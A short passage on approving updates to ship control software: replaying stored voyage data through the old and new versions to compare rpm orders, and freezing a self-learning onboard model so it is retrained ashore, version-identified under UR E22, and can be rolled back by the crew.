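Discarding the old record after every update would be too strict and could discourage suppliers from correcting known faults. A fairer method is to run stored voyage data through both versions. Where the orders match within, say, 1 rpm, the old record still provides some evidence, and reviewers can concentrate on the differences. The replay is not a complete test, because a different order would have changed the ship's speed and therefore the later readings.

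A model that keeps learning on board is the hardest to test and approve, because it could change between the sea trial and the first voyage, and a surveyor could not tell which version had passed. UR E22 requires a unique identity for each software version, so it is sensible to freeze the model on board, collect the data, and retrain it ashore. The ship then receives the new version in port, with its test results, and the crew can go back to the old version if the new one's commands look wrong.
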